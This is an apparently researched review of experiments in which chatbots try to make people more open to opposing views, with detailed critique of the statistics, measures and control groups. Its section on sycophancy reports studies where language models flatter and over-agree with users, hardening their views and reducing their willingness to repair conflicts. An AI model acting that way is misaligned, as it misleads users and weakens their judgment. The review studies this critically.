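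Participants rated six statements about humility from 1 to 7 before the conversation, right after it and 14 days later. Of the 400 participants, 346 answered all three times. Right after the conversation, the average rating had risen by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. The difference was still 0.19 after 14 days. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between people with different personalities.

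The researchers call the effect moderate because Hedges' g, a version of d with a small correction for sample size, was 0.46. Their published figures suggest that they divided the difference by the spread of the change scores, about 0.40. People differ from each other in humility far more than they change in one sitting, and the spread of their ratings beforehand was 0.76. Dividing by that spread gives about 0.25, which most researchers would call small. Both calculations are legitimate, but readers comparing this study with another need to know which one each team used.

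#### Which individuals changed?

An average rise of 0.19 could mean that everybody moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot. Mahjabin and Baten checked this with a reliable change index, which compares one person's change with how much the ratings would vary anyway. Someone who answers the same six questions twice in an afternoon rarely gives identical answers, even if nothing has happened in between.

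The calculation starts from the spread of the ratings before the conversation, 0.763, and from Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions. An alpha of 1 would mean no random error. Here it was 0.864, so the typical error in one person's score is:

0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) = 0.281

A change score involves two measurements, each with its own error, so its typical error is larger:

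√2 × 0.281 = 0.398

The index is the person's change divided by 0.398. If random error were the only influence, about 95% of people would have an index between −1.96 and 1.96. A rise therefore counts as reliable if it is more than 0.78 points (1.96 × 0.398).

To pass, a participant had to add at least five points in total across the questionnaire's six answers. Raising four answers by one point each increases the average by 0.67 and gives an index of 1.68, which falls short. Raising five increases the average by 0.83 and gives an index of 2.09, which passes.

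In the humility group, 14.5% of participants (29 people) showed a reliable rise in humility, against 4.5% (9 people) in the control group. Reliable falls were rare, with two in the humility group and five in the control group. The conversation therefore seems to have caused a reliable rise in about one participant in ten. The other 171 people in the humility group may include many who became a little humbler, since the index can't separate a small real change in one person from noise.

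The index also can't separate a change in humility from a change in how people fill in the form, because its formula allows only for random error. If a participant has worked out which answers sound best and shifts all six answers to match, the change will count as reliable improvement.

#### Did the chatbot teach the test?

That possibility is serious here because the questionnaire covers the same three ideas as the chatbot's instructions. It has six statements, two for each idea.

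| What the chatbot taught | One of the matching statements |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the limits of one's knowledge | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" |
| Openness to opposing viewpoints | "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own" |
| Willingness to revise beliefs on strong evidence | "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence" |

A participant who had spent 12 minutes with a friendly tutor explaining why these are good things, and making up examples of them, would know what a good answer looked like, while the control group had no such lesson. Participants may also have come to understand the statements differently. A man who used to think "reconsider" meant giving in might now think it means listening politely, and so rate himself higher for the same behaviour.

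Mahjabin and Baten give several reasons for using self-report. They argue that a behavioural test of general humility would be hard to build because most candidate behaviours have other causes. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just hate conflict, and someone who looks up more information may be anxious. The questionnaire does not ask people outright how humble they are. Earlier studies found that the wish to look good does not unduly affect the answers, and that people with higher scores seek more information and acknowledge their limits more readily.

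Behavioural tests are hard to build, which is a fair reason to use a questionnaire but not a reason to trust this particular rise. The earlier studies are better evidence, but their participants had not just had a lesson in the subject. Similarly, a vocabulary test is a decent guide to how much a child reads, but if the teacher hands out the word list first, scores will go up whether or not the child reads more.

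The result at 14 days rules out a passing mood, but people may have remembered the lesson, or remembered their previous answers and wanted to be consistent. Changes varied more in the humility group than in the control group. Mahjabin and Baten see this as a sign that people engaged with the ideas to different degrees, but differences in how closely people paid attention to the lesson would produce the same pattern.

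The experiment shows that a short, structured conversation can make people agree more with a set of ideas about humility, and that they still do two weeks later. To show that participants had become humbler, researchers would need to measure something the chatbot didn't teach. They could ask participants to rate whether opponents have good reasons for their views on an issue the chatbot never mentioned, or ask friends who don't know about the conversation whether the participant listens.

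Chatbots that argue for the other side can run into the same problem. If a bot tells Martin that vegans "have good reasons" and he then rates that same sentence, he may just repeat what the bot said. It would be better for the bot to give the reasons and let him draw the conclusion.

### When a higher rating is a mistake

Researchers treat higher scores on all these measures as better. Stanley and colleagues found that people have a low opinion of their opponents' reasons. If that opinion is usually unfair, a chatbot that raises the ratings will usually make them more accurate. But on some questions one side does have better reasons, and a low rating of the other side's reasons may be correct.

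Among the topics that Farag and colleagues used, vaccination is the obvious example of one where a higher good-reasons rating may not be an improvement. One person may have refused a COVID-19 vaccine after a severe reaction to an earlier injection. Brand and colleagues mention another reason for refusing, "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". (A participant had attributed this belief to "idiots", and the researchers removed the insult and put the rest in the first person.) If one participant learns about the severe reaction and another starts to worry about trackers, both may raise their rating by a point, and the scores won't show that the first has understood something while the second has been misled. Nobody had fact-checked the statements in that experiment, so a rise on vaccination is harder to welcome than a rise on veganism.

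When a position is hostile to other people's rights, the two sides may not disagree about the facts. Someone who wants to bar a religious minority from public office may have lost a brother in a terrorist attack. That loss explains the view and may make the person easier to pity, but it is not a good reason to exclude anybody from office. A good-reasons rating does not clearly separate explaining a view from justifying it. Democratic reciprocity is a better measure here, since Argyle and colleagues say explicitly that it does not mean condoning problematic ideas. But it is limited because it has to go both ways, and a movement that would silence its opponents is not offering them the same right in return.

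Many people already believe that openness has limits. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* reports that participants in Wheeler and Hussein's experiments thought much better of a party member who blocked an opponent than of one who followed him. According to Stanford GSB, participants who did not consider the opponent immoral did not object to following him. So people object to openness toward those they consider immoral. That principle is defensible, but they may not apply it well, since the opponent had only expressed views typical of his party.

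For *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built Infobot, a chatbot that gave equal space to both sides on climate change. It offered eight headlines in random order. Four led to mainstream articles in favour of climate action. Of the other four, two described a secret plot by powerful people and two argued against alarmism. Participants read summaries of at least four articles and then rated the chatbot.

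In both studies, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than others did, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. The researchers sorted the 177 Americans in the first study by belief in conspiracies generally, and the 58 people in the second by belief in conspiracies about the climate. The believers also intended more strongly to use such a chatbot again.

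Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports that believers in the first study opened about as many mainstream articles as other people did, but spent significantly less time reading them than reading the alternative ones. They may have liked the chatbot because it presented their views as equal to the science. Everyone used the same balanced version, so the studies can't show how much of the trust came from the balance. Trusting a chatbot and being willing to use it also aren't evidence of openness to the other side.

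Shreya Dubey, who led the research, told Dolan that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation if others applied it carelessly. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but a reader who sees four headlines on each side could easily conclude that they disagree. Free Press Journal's *New Research Shows Major AI Chatbots Often Engage In Conspiracy Discussions* argues more broadly that even seemingly harmless conspiracy theories are risky for a chatbot to discuss, because people who accept one become more likely to accept others. But someone who distrusts newspapers may never read a mainstream article unless it comes from a source that also takes their side seriously. Dubey thinks tools that feel balanced may be the best chance of reaching such people.

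Other researchers have defined success in the opposite way. TechRadar's *Can AI make you less gullible or is it a conspiracy?* describes an experiment in which 2,190 people discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants said which theory they found credible and why, and talking to the chatbot reduced belief in conspiracies by about 20%. A user who came away thinking the case for the theory was stronger would have counted as a failure in that experiment, but might have counted as a success under the good-reasons rating.

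Researchers can reduce the conflict by matching the questions to the kind of disagreement. Disagreements about veganism and Brexit are largely about values, so a good-reasons rating is a reasonable main outcome for them. When the dispute is over facts, researchers should ask separately whether the other side's view is understandable and whether the evidence supports it. Participants should also mark a few specific claims as true or false before and after the conversation. If they became more willing to believe both that vaccine refusers are worried about their children and that vaccines contain trackers, the good-reasons rating would probably rise, even though the belief in trackers should count against the chatbot.

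## Designing the chatbot's side of the conversation

After choosing their questions, researchers decide what the chatbot will say to Martin. With current language models, this mostly means writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user doesn't see. Farag and colleagues instead had to train their argument bot on the wizards' conversations. A system prompt may be only a page long, and researchers can change a single line of it, which makes it much easier to test what each feature of a conversation does.

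The main choices are whether the bot agrees or disagrees with the user, how it words its disagreement, whether it supplies arguments or asks questions, and which side the user has to defend. Suppose Martin has said there is nothing wrong with drinking milk. The replies below are invented.

| Design | What the chatbot might reply |
|---|---|
| Opposing, blunt | "That is wrong. Dairy farms separate calves from their mothers." |
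| Opposing, receptive | "I can see why milk seems harmless, since milking doesn't hurt the cow. Some people might still worry that dairy farms separate calves from their mothers." |
| Opposing, receptive, with a question | The same reply, followed by "How does that fit with the way you think about animals?" |
| Questions only | "Is there anything about dairy farming that has ever bothered you?" |
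| Agreeing | "Good point. Milk is also a cheap source of protein." |

### Opposing the user or agreeing

A chatbot that agrees with Martin is a realistic alternative to one that opposes him, though it seems unlikely to open his mind. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too readily or flattering them, is common in language models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

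Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, compared agreeing chatbots with disagreeable ones that challenged people's beliefs. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. But people preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose them when they could. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for using opposing chatbots outside experiments, where people aren't paid to stay in the conversation.

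Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts presented by the agreeing chatbots changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while being validated made the experience enjoyable. If validation can be separated from one-sided facts, a chatbot could validate Martin as a person while giving him facts from the other side.

A chatbot's agreement may also affect how people think about the person they disagree with. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot about a personal conflict left people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers' explanation is that sycophantic replies are less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Personal conflicts differ from disputes about veganism, but a chatbot that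 leaves out vegans' reasons is unlikely to help Martin see them.

Comparing an agreeing chatbot with an opposing one can't show which of them had the effect. If participants are less extreme after talking to the opposing chatbot than after talking to the agreeing one, the opposing chatbot may have moderated their views, the agreeing one may have hardened them, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) therefore included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

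In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar three-way comparison to test chatbots as preparation for talking to a person. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot for at least five rounds. One version disagreed with whatever the student argued, another agreed, and a third, balanced version gave one argument for the student's view and one against it.

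After talking to the opposing bot, 16 of 27 students (59%) gave a different answer, either switching sides or becoming unsure. So did 9 of 27 (33%) with the agreeing bot and 9 of 29 (31%) with the balanced one. Oddly, a third of the students with the agreeing bot left a position it had just spent several minutes supporting. Many of them probably had no firm opinion to begin with, so some of the 59% would have changed their answer anyway.

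The evidence that opposition did more is also weak. Song and colleagues write in their summary that the opposing bot changed significantly more opinions than either of the others, but in their tests the difference was significant only against the balanced bot. Even that difference (p about 0.03) would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

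Each student then discussed the same question by text with a research assistant, who used scripted arguments, disagreeing at first and slowly moving toward a consensus. Students who had talked to the agreeing bot expressed agreement with the assistant in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for students who had talked to the opposing bot. So talking to an agreeable partner may make people more agreeable in their next conversation, even with someone who disagrees. However, the statistical test treated all 502 exchanges as independent. Exchanges from the same student resemble each other, so the test makes the difference look more certain than it is.

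The students trusted the opposing bot least, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing bot and 5.49 for the balanced one. This may be partly because it was instructed to oppose whatever the student said, so it switched sides if the student did. One student found it unreliable because it had adopted the student's opinion when questioned. A prompt for Martin's chatbot should therefore tell it to present the case for veganism throughout, not simply to disagree with him. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, similarly used instructions meant to make the model maintain a stance without actively persuading.

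### Blunt or receptive wording

A chatbot can argue the opposing side courteously without conceding the argument. One way to do this is through conversational receptiveness, which is wording that signals a willingness to engage with the other person's view. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) lists its main features as hedging claims, pointing out areas of agreement, acknowledging the other perspective and phrasing things positively. For example, the wizards' stock phrase "I see what you mean, but..." acknowledges the other person's view before disagreeing with it.

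Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this kind of wording in two experiments in early 2025, with 1,035 American adults in the final samples. Participants first rated their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. They were then asked to write at least three sentences about the issue on which they were furthest from the middle, and this text became the first message to a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini. Participants had to send at least six messages and knew they were talking to an AI.

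The experiments used four chatbots:

- The blunt bot gave counterarguments and avoided receptive wording.
- The receptive bot gave counterarguments with hedges and acknowledgements. It appeared only in the first experiment.
- The listening bot did the same and ended every message with active listening, mainly by asking questions.
- The control bot had a pleasant conversation about the participant's experience with firefighters.

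Hruschka and Appel checked whether the bots had followed their prompts. Software that counts markers of receptiveness measured very large differences between the blunt bot and the two polite ones. In the second experiment, participants also rated the listening bot as a far better listener than the blunt one (d = 3.50).

The table combines both experiments. Positive numbers favour the listening bot.

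| Outcome | Listening bot against control, d | Listening bot against blunt bot, d |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme position on the issue | 0.27 | No detectable difference |
| Warmth toward a person who disagrees | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Kinder ratings of that person's traits | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The counterarguments moderated people's positions whether the bot was blunt or listened. Compared with the control, the blunt bot moderated positions by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as the listening bot did. The change scores had a standard deviation of about 1.14 points, so this effect is roughly a third of a point. Participants began about 4 points from the middle of the scale, where the maximum distance was 5.

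Participants moved toward the middle by more than that, about 0.6 points on average across all the groups, but this figure includes the people who talked about firefighters. The survey had picked each person's most extreme answer, and an answer at the end of a scale can only move toward the middle. Some movement was likely whatever the conversation was about, so only the differences between groups show the effect of the counterarguments. In the first experiment alone, those differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence on positions depends on combining the two experiments.

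#### Why 0.23 and 0.55 are both right

The listening bot's two results for warmth differ because the blunt bot did worse than the control chat about firefighters. If the control group's average change in warmth is set to zero, the listening bot's group is at +0.23 and the blunt bot's group is 0.55 lower, at about −0.32. So more than half of the 0.55 difference reflects harm done by the blunt bot, and only 0.23 is a gain over a pleasant conversation about something else. A researcher who compared only the two political chatbots would have found a medium-sized benefit of receptiveness, but could not have known that much of it came from avoiding rudeness.

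Participants also rated how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic the person would be, and these trait ratings show no such harm. The listening bot's group scored 0.31 better than both the control group and the blunt bot's group, so the latter two must have ended up about level. This may be because irritation from an unpleasant chat affects a single warmth rating more than it affects answers to six questions about someone's character.

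The receptive bot that did not ask questions had almost exactly the same effect on warmth as the control (d = −0.01), but warmth was 0.55 higher than with the blunt bot. Its trait ratings were 0.21 higher than the control's, a difference that was not significant. In the first experiment, receptive wording alone prevented the loss of warmth seen with the blunt bot but did not detectably increase warmth above the control.

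The listening bot did significantly better than the control and the receptive bot did not, but this doesn't show that the two bots differ or that the questions made the difference. The listening bot's results also come from two experiments, and the receptive bot's from only one. Hruschka and Appel dropped the receptive bot from the second experiment because they had not seen differing effects in the first. To find out what the questions add, a researcher would need to compare the two bots directly, with enough people in each group to detect a difference of perhaps 0.2.

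#### Humility and willingness to talk again

Hruschka and Appel also report that the listening bot increased intellectual humility about the issue (d = 0.26), but they do not name the comparison group where they give that figure. The abstract describes a benefit of high over low receptiveness, which suggests the comparison was with the blunt bot, but their hypothesis mentions both the blunt bot and the control.

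The statistical model for the second experiment shows how far each group's average change in humility was from the average of the three groups. The difference was +0.14 for the listening bot's group and −0.11 for the blunt bot's. The three differences must add up to zero, so the control group's was about −0.03. On a 7-point scale, the listening bot's group therefore had an average change about 0.17 points higher than the control group's and 0.25 points higher than the blunt bot's. Dividing by the spread of the change scores, 0.72, gives a d of about 0.24 against the control and 0.35 against the blunt bot. These rough estimates suggest that the gain over the control was small. They can't be used to determine which comparison the published 0.26 describes, because that figure also includes the first experiment, which measured humility only after the conversation.

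People were more willing to talk to someone who disagrees with them after chatting with the listening bot than after chatting with the blunt one (d = 0.29). This result calls for similar caution because Hruschka and Appel had planned only that comparison. The listening bot may have encouraged people, or the blunt one may have put them off.

Talking to the listening bot also made participants' own messages more receptive than those of people who talked to the blunt bot (d = 0.61) or the control bot (d = 0.49). The effect did not carry over to their replies to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

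#### People removed after the conversation

Hruschka and Appel collected 600 responses in the first experiment and 610 in the second, then removed 92 and 83 of them, about 14% in total. They set the exclusion rules in advance, so they could not choose whom to remove after seeing the results. But they excluded people after assigning them to a chatbot, which raises the same worry as the missing ratings in the wizard group. If the blunt bot annoyed people into answering carelessly, removing those people would make the bot look less harmful than it was. The main text gives only the total number of exclusions. Any study of this kind should report exclusions for each chatbot, with the reasons.

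### Separating tone from evidence

Changing a bot's tone can change its arguments. A model told to be blunt may write shorter replies with less evidence, and a researcher might then credit politeness with an effect that came from better evidence. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* avoided this by building each counterargument from parts. Participants wrote what they thought about a political issue that mattered to them. The language model then wrote the tone, the party label, the justification and the attitude to compromise in separate steps, and the software joined the sentences into a reply from an invented social media user. The model wrote each part independently of the others, so a polite tone could not lead it to give better evidence.

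The experiment is especially relevant to openness because its outcome measure combined three questions: whether there are valid reasons for holding a different view on the issue, whether opponents are less intelligent, and whether they don't know what they are talking about. This is close to the good-reasons rating with two character ratings added. Respect and evidence both increased openness. An offer to keep discussing and perhaps compromise made no detectable difference to openness, although it improved participants' replies.

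The experiment compared evidence with an expression of anger, sadness or frustration that contained no argument. It therefore shows that giving people some evidence works better than giving them none. It doesn't show that statistics work better than a story or a moral argument, and in the study that compared personal experience with facts, participants respected experience more.

Each participant saw one reply, which always opposed their view. The experiment had no comparison group that read nothing or read about something else, so it can't show whether respect increased openness or sarcasm such as "Utter nonsense" reduced it. Hruschka and Appel's result for warmth suggests that both are possible. Tone and evidence had no detectable effect on participants' positions or certainty, which fits Hruschka and Appel's finding that the blunt and listening bots moderated positions equally.

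Some researchers also assign the chatbot a political party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the chatbot may share the participant's party but disagree with them, or support the opposing party but agree with them.

### Giving arguments or asking questions

People often resist arguments that others press on them, so a chatbot might do better by getting Martin to produce his own. Counsellors do this with a technique called motivational interviewing, in which they ask about a person's experiences and mixed feelings and help the person voice their own reasons for changing.

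Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared this technique with more direct approaches. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on whether schools should restrict teachers from bringing their social and political views into the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their starting position in one of four ways. It wrote a single general message, wrote a single message tailored to the person's background, argued with them over six turns, or conducted a six-turn motivational interview. The researchers instructed it not to introduce new arguments during the interview. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

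In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the general message, the tailored message and the argument all moved positions by similar amounts. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 percentage points between approaches, so any differences among these three effects are probably smaller than that. The significant effects were about 2.5 to 4 points. The interview was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The researchers had expected the interview to work best and the general message worst.

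In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and researchers then ran further tests to find out why. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

This is consistent with Hruschka and Appel, whose listening bot both asked questions and gave counterarguments. It suggests that questions are a poor substitute for reasons. That makes sense if the aim is for Martin to learn why people become vegan, because asking him how he feels about dairy farming won't tell him what happens to dairy calves.

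A questioning bot may still be useful for a different aim, such as helping people examine their own view before they hear someone else's. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a neutral chatbot that talks to people for seven minutes before a group discussion of a policy. It helps them state their main views, separate what they know from what they assume, and explore opposing perspectives. Its replies are limited to two or three sentences, which is a sensible rule for any chatbot meant to let people talk.

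#### When positions move but respect does not

Argyle and colleagues also measured democratic reciprocity, which they describe here as willingness to see opposing views as reasonable and deserving of respect while still disagreeing. On immigration, no approach increased it significantly, though most had moved people's positions closer to their opponents'. On schools, it rose after the argument and after the interview, but not after either single message.

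Good arguments don't necessarily make people more open. Participants who read a persuasive message often moved some way toward the other side's position without thinking any better of the people who held it. In the team's earlier experiment on gun laws, reciprocity rose without any extra change in participants' positions, so either can change without the other.

The difference between the two topics may come from what the chatbot said. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the chatbot often argued for tolerance of diversity when discussing schools, so the reciprocity questions partly covered an argument people had just heard. Mahjabin and Baten's humility chatbot raised the same concern. This explanation fits the arguing chatbot better than the interviewing one, which was not supposed to introduce arguments. A conversation may also create some respect that a single message doesn't, and immigration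 may have been too heated a subject for this effect to show.

Conversation added little to how much people changed their positions. *Search or Chat?* (2026) found something similar when people used either a chatbot or a search engine to learn about debated topics. Chatbot users reported an average of 2.77 new arguments and search engine users 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of chatbot users did not change their attitude, and neither did a similar proportion of search engine users. Researchers who build a chatbot to open minds should therefore be able to say what they expect the conversation to add to a page of good arguments, and should test it against such a page.

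Argyle and colleagues also checked whether their four approaches differed in the content of their arguments as well as the style. They had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and plotted them. Apart from the expected split between liberal and conservative arguments, the summaries from the different approaches overlapped heavily. This check is easy to run and would be useful in any experiment that compares a blunt bot with a polite one.

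### Which side the user argues

In all these designs, Martin defends his own opinion. He could instead play devil's advocate and argue for veganism. Teachers who run classroom debates often assign students to the side they disagree with, and some studies have found that this reduces polarization. The theory is that people find arguments more convincing when they have thought of them themselves.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether it also works with a chatbot. Of the 527 Americans they recruited, all of whom identified as Republicans or Democrats, 469 talked to GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. GPT-5.1 is newer than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 systems used in most of the experiments described so far. The first session covered postal voting, public health policy, trade unions, and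 oil and gas drilling.

The researchers presented the conversation as a role-playing game in which participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party and had to take the opposite position. The chatbot opened with a provocative remark. It then asked for an argument, responded to it and wrapped up the point, repeating these steps up to three times on different parts of the topic. The median conversation lasted about 16 minutes.

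The chatbot always argued against the position the participant had to defend, which is key to understanding the results. If Martin had to defend eating meat, which he really supports, the bot would argue for veganism and he would hear the other side's reasons. If he had to defend veganism, he would have to think of those reasons himself while the bot argued fluently for his real opinion.

Zhu and colleagues found that defending one's own view did more than devil's advocacy to narrow the gap between how people rated their own side and their opponents (d = 0.21), although the researchers had expected the opposite. It also moved people's positions further toward the other side (d = 0.20). Both differences are small, and they come from ratings taken immediately after the conversation.

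Part of the difference may have arisen because about 17% of the people asked to argue against their own view, which was the harder task, didn't do it. Zhu and colleagues rightly kept them in the analysis, because removing them would have left an unusually open-minded group to compare with everyone who had the easier task. The results therefore describe what happens when people are asked to play devil's advocate, including those who refuse or forget. An analysis limited to people who followed the instructions showed a similar pattern with less certainty.

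#### Was the chatbot better than an essay?

The essay writers also argued either for their own view or against it. In the table, a positive number means people who talked to the chatbot did better than people who wrote an essay arguing the same side.

| Outcome | Defending one's own view, d | Arguing the other side, d |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap between ratings of own side and opponents | 0.33 (p = 0.058) | −0.08 (p = 0.681) |
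| Position moved toward the other side | 0.43 (p = 0.017) | No detectable advantage |
| Understanding of the other side's perspective during the task | 0.74 (p < 0.001) | −0.53 (p = 0.024) |

When Zhu and colleagues combined the two sides, the chatbot had no significant advantage over the essay in reducing the gap, their main outcome. The combined result hides a plausible difference between the sides. People who write an essay defending their own view never have to consider the other side, so an opposing chatbot exposes them to its arguments. Those who write an essay for the other side can already concentrate on its reasons, and a chatbot that keeps arguing back may interfere with this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot support their true opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it.

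The essay groups were too small for firm conclusions, with 29 people in each if the 58 were divided equally. Given the p-value of 0.058, the true advantage in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.67. For people arguing the other side, the range is roughly −0.46 to 0.30, so the chatbot might be moderately worse than an essay or somewhat better. Zhu and colleagues put most participants in the chatbot groups because they mainly wanted to compare kinds of conversation. They also removed 27% of completed first sessions after quality checks, so, as with Hruschka and Appel's exclusions, some groups may have lost more people than others.

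People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up with lower support for democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.35, p = 0.024). Zhu and colleagues point out that 44% of participants had the highest possible score beforehand, so the scale could record a fall more easily than a rise. That helps to explain why nobody improved much, but it explains the difference between the groups less well, because the essay writers answered on the same scale. Chance is a more likely explanation, since the comparison involved very few essay writers and was one of many that the researchers made without adjusting the p-values. By the end of the second session, two weeks later, people who had defended their own view showed no significant overall change. The result is weak evidence of harm, but a good reason to include an outcome that could get worse.

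#### When politeness mattered less

Zhu and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. The debate version tried to win and used openings such as "No offense, but...", while the discussion version looked for common ground and said things like "Help me see what I'm missing...". The two versions did about equally well with people defending their own view, but among people arguing the other side, the discussion reduced the gap between ratings of the two sides more than the debate did (d = 0.26).

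Hruschka and Appel, by contrast, found that a blunt bot left people feeling colder toward their opponents. Their bot was instructed to avoid the language of receptiveness altogether, whereas Zhu's bot debated participants as part of a game, and both versions ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. People may tolerate an opponent who is trying to win much better than one who doesn't acknowledge anything they say. The two teams also asked different questions about opponents, so their results are not directly comparable.

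Arguing the other side against the chatbot, the harder task, may have had a delayed benefit. People who did it scored slightly higher on a general perspective-taking scale two weeks later than at the end of the first session. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and only 10 essay writers were available for comparison. They suggest that people may forget the chatbot's arguments sooner than the ones they had to think of themselves.

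## Choosing a comparison group and ruling out other causes

A chatbot's effect is always measured against something else, so researchers have to decide what other participants will do while Martin hears about dairy calves. Hruschka and Appel's listening bot appeared to increase warmth more than twice as much when compared with a blunt bot as when compared with a chat about firefighters.

The right comparison group depends on which other explanation the researchers most need to rule out. If Martin's good-reasons rating rises from 3 to 5, the chatbot's arguments are one possible cause. But people rarely give the same answer to a question twice, so his rating might have changed anyway. He may also have enjoyed the chat, thought properly about veganism for the first time in years, or guessed what the researchers wanted. A comparison group rules out an explanation when that explanation applies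 equally to both groups.

| What the comparison group does | What this rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the questions twice, with no conversation | Chance changes in answers; events in the news | Chatting to any bot; thinking about the topic; demand effects |
| Makes small talk with a chatbot | The above, plus the novelty and pleasure of chatting | Thinking about the topic; demand effects |
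| Has a neutral talk with a chatbot on the same topic | The above, plus thinking about the topic | The bot's manner instead of its arguments; some demand effects |
| Reads the same arguments as static text | The arguments alone, as the reason the chatbot did better | Being able to reply; more time spent; enjoyment |
| Talks to a human partner | Conversation in general, as the reason the chatbot did better | Differences in courtesy, speed or knowledge; what people expect of a human |
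| Talks to a chatbot that agrees | Chatting to a bot about the topic | Harm done by the agreeing bot; demand effects |

Suppose the average rating rises by 0.1 among people who only give their rating twice, by 0.2 after a neutral talk about veganism, by 0.4 after a page of arguments and by 0.5 after a talk with the opposing chatbot. The chatbot's effect is then 0.4 compared with doing nothing, 0.3 compared with the neutral talk and 0.1 compared with the page. The 0.3 is what hearing the other side adds to thinking about the topic, and the 0.1 is the benefit of using a chatbot instead of a leaflet. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 16 times as many people as detecting one of 0.4.

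### How a demand effect arises

Martin produces a demand effect only if he notices what the study is about, guesses that the researchers hope for a higher rating, wants to help them, and then changes his answer from 3 to 4 while thinking no better of vegans than before. The topic is easy to notice when a survey asks whether vegans have good reasons, a chatbot spends 15 minutes giving him those reasons, and the survey then repeats the question. He might want to help out of politeness or because he is worried about being paid. If he isn't paying attention or doesn't care what the researchers want, there is no demand effect. If he resents being steered, he may even lower his rating.

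Farag and colleagues' holiday chat can't remove this problem. Someone who has just described a week in Spain has no particular reason to think that the researchers want a kinder opinion of vegans. Only the people who have just discussed veganism have had a hint about which way to move:

change after the argument = real effect + drift + demand effect after an argument

change after the holiday chat = drift + demand effect after a holiday chat

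Subtracting the second line from the first removes the drift, but the result still combines the real effect with the difference between the two demand effects. The wizards' lead of 0.27 points over the holiday group (0.35 − 0.08) therefore includes both. A neutral talk about veganism would be a better control because both groups would return to a question they had just discussed. It would still be imperfect because a bot that argues for one side gives a clearer hint about what the researchers expect than a bot that doesn't.

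### How large demand effects are in surveys

The most direct way to find out is to tell some participants what the researchers expect and see whether they oblige. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this with five well-known experiments, which they repeated in online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one of the experiments, people chose between news stories, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer a story from an outlet friendly to their own party. If participants try to please researchers, that preference should be stronger among those who know the hypothesis. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two differences:

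(treated − control, among people who know the hypothesis) − (treated − control, among everyone else)

Mummolo and Peterson found no sign that knowing the hypothesis made the effects larger. In one survey, some participants read the opposite prediction, that people would prefer outlets critical of their party because they try to be open-minded. Reading it made no detectable difference either.

The researchers then offered some participants an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by about 5. It had no detectable effect on participants from the survey company Qualtrics. Some people can evidently adjust their answers to support a hypothesis when paid to, but they don't seem to do so without payment.

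Participants might also guess the hypothesis. About a third of those who had not read it picked it from a list of six or seven. Mummolo and Peterson checked whether people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed a larger effect in the next. Their effect was 6 percentage points larger, but the difference could be due to chance. If the difference was real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the average result by 2 to 3 points, because the correct guessers made up about 38% of the sample.

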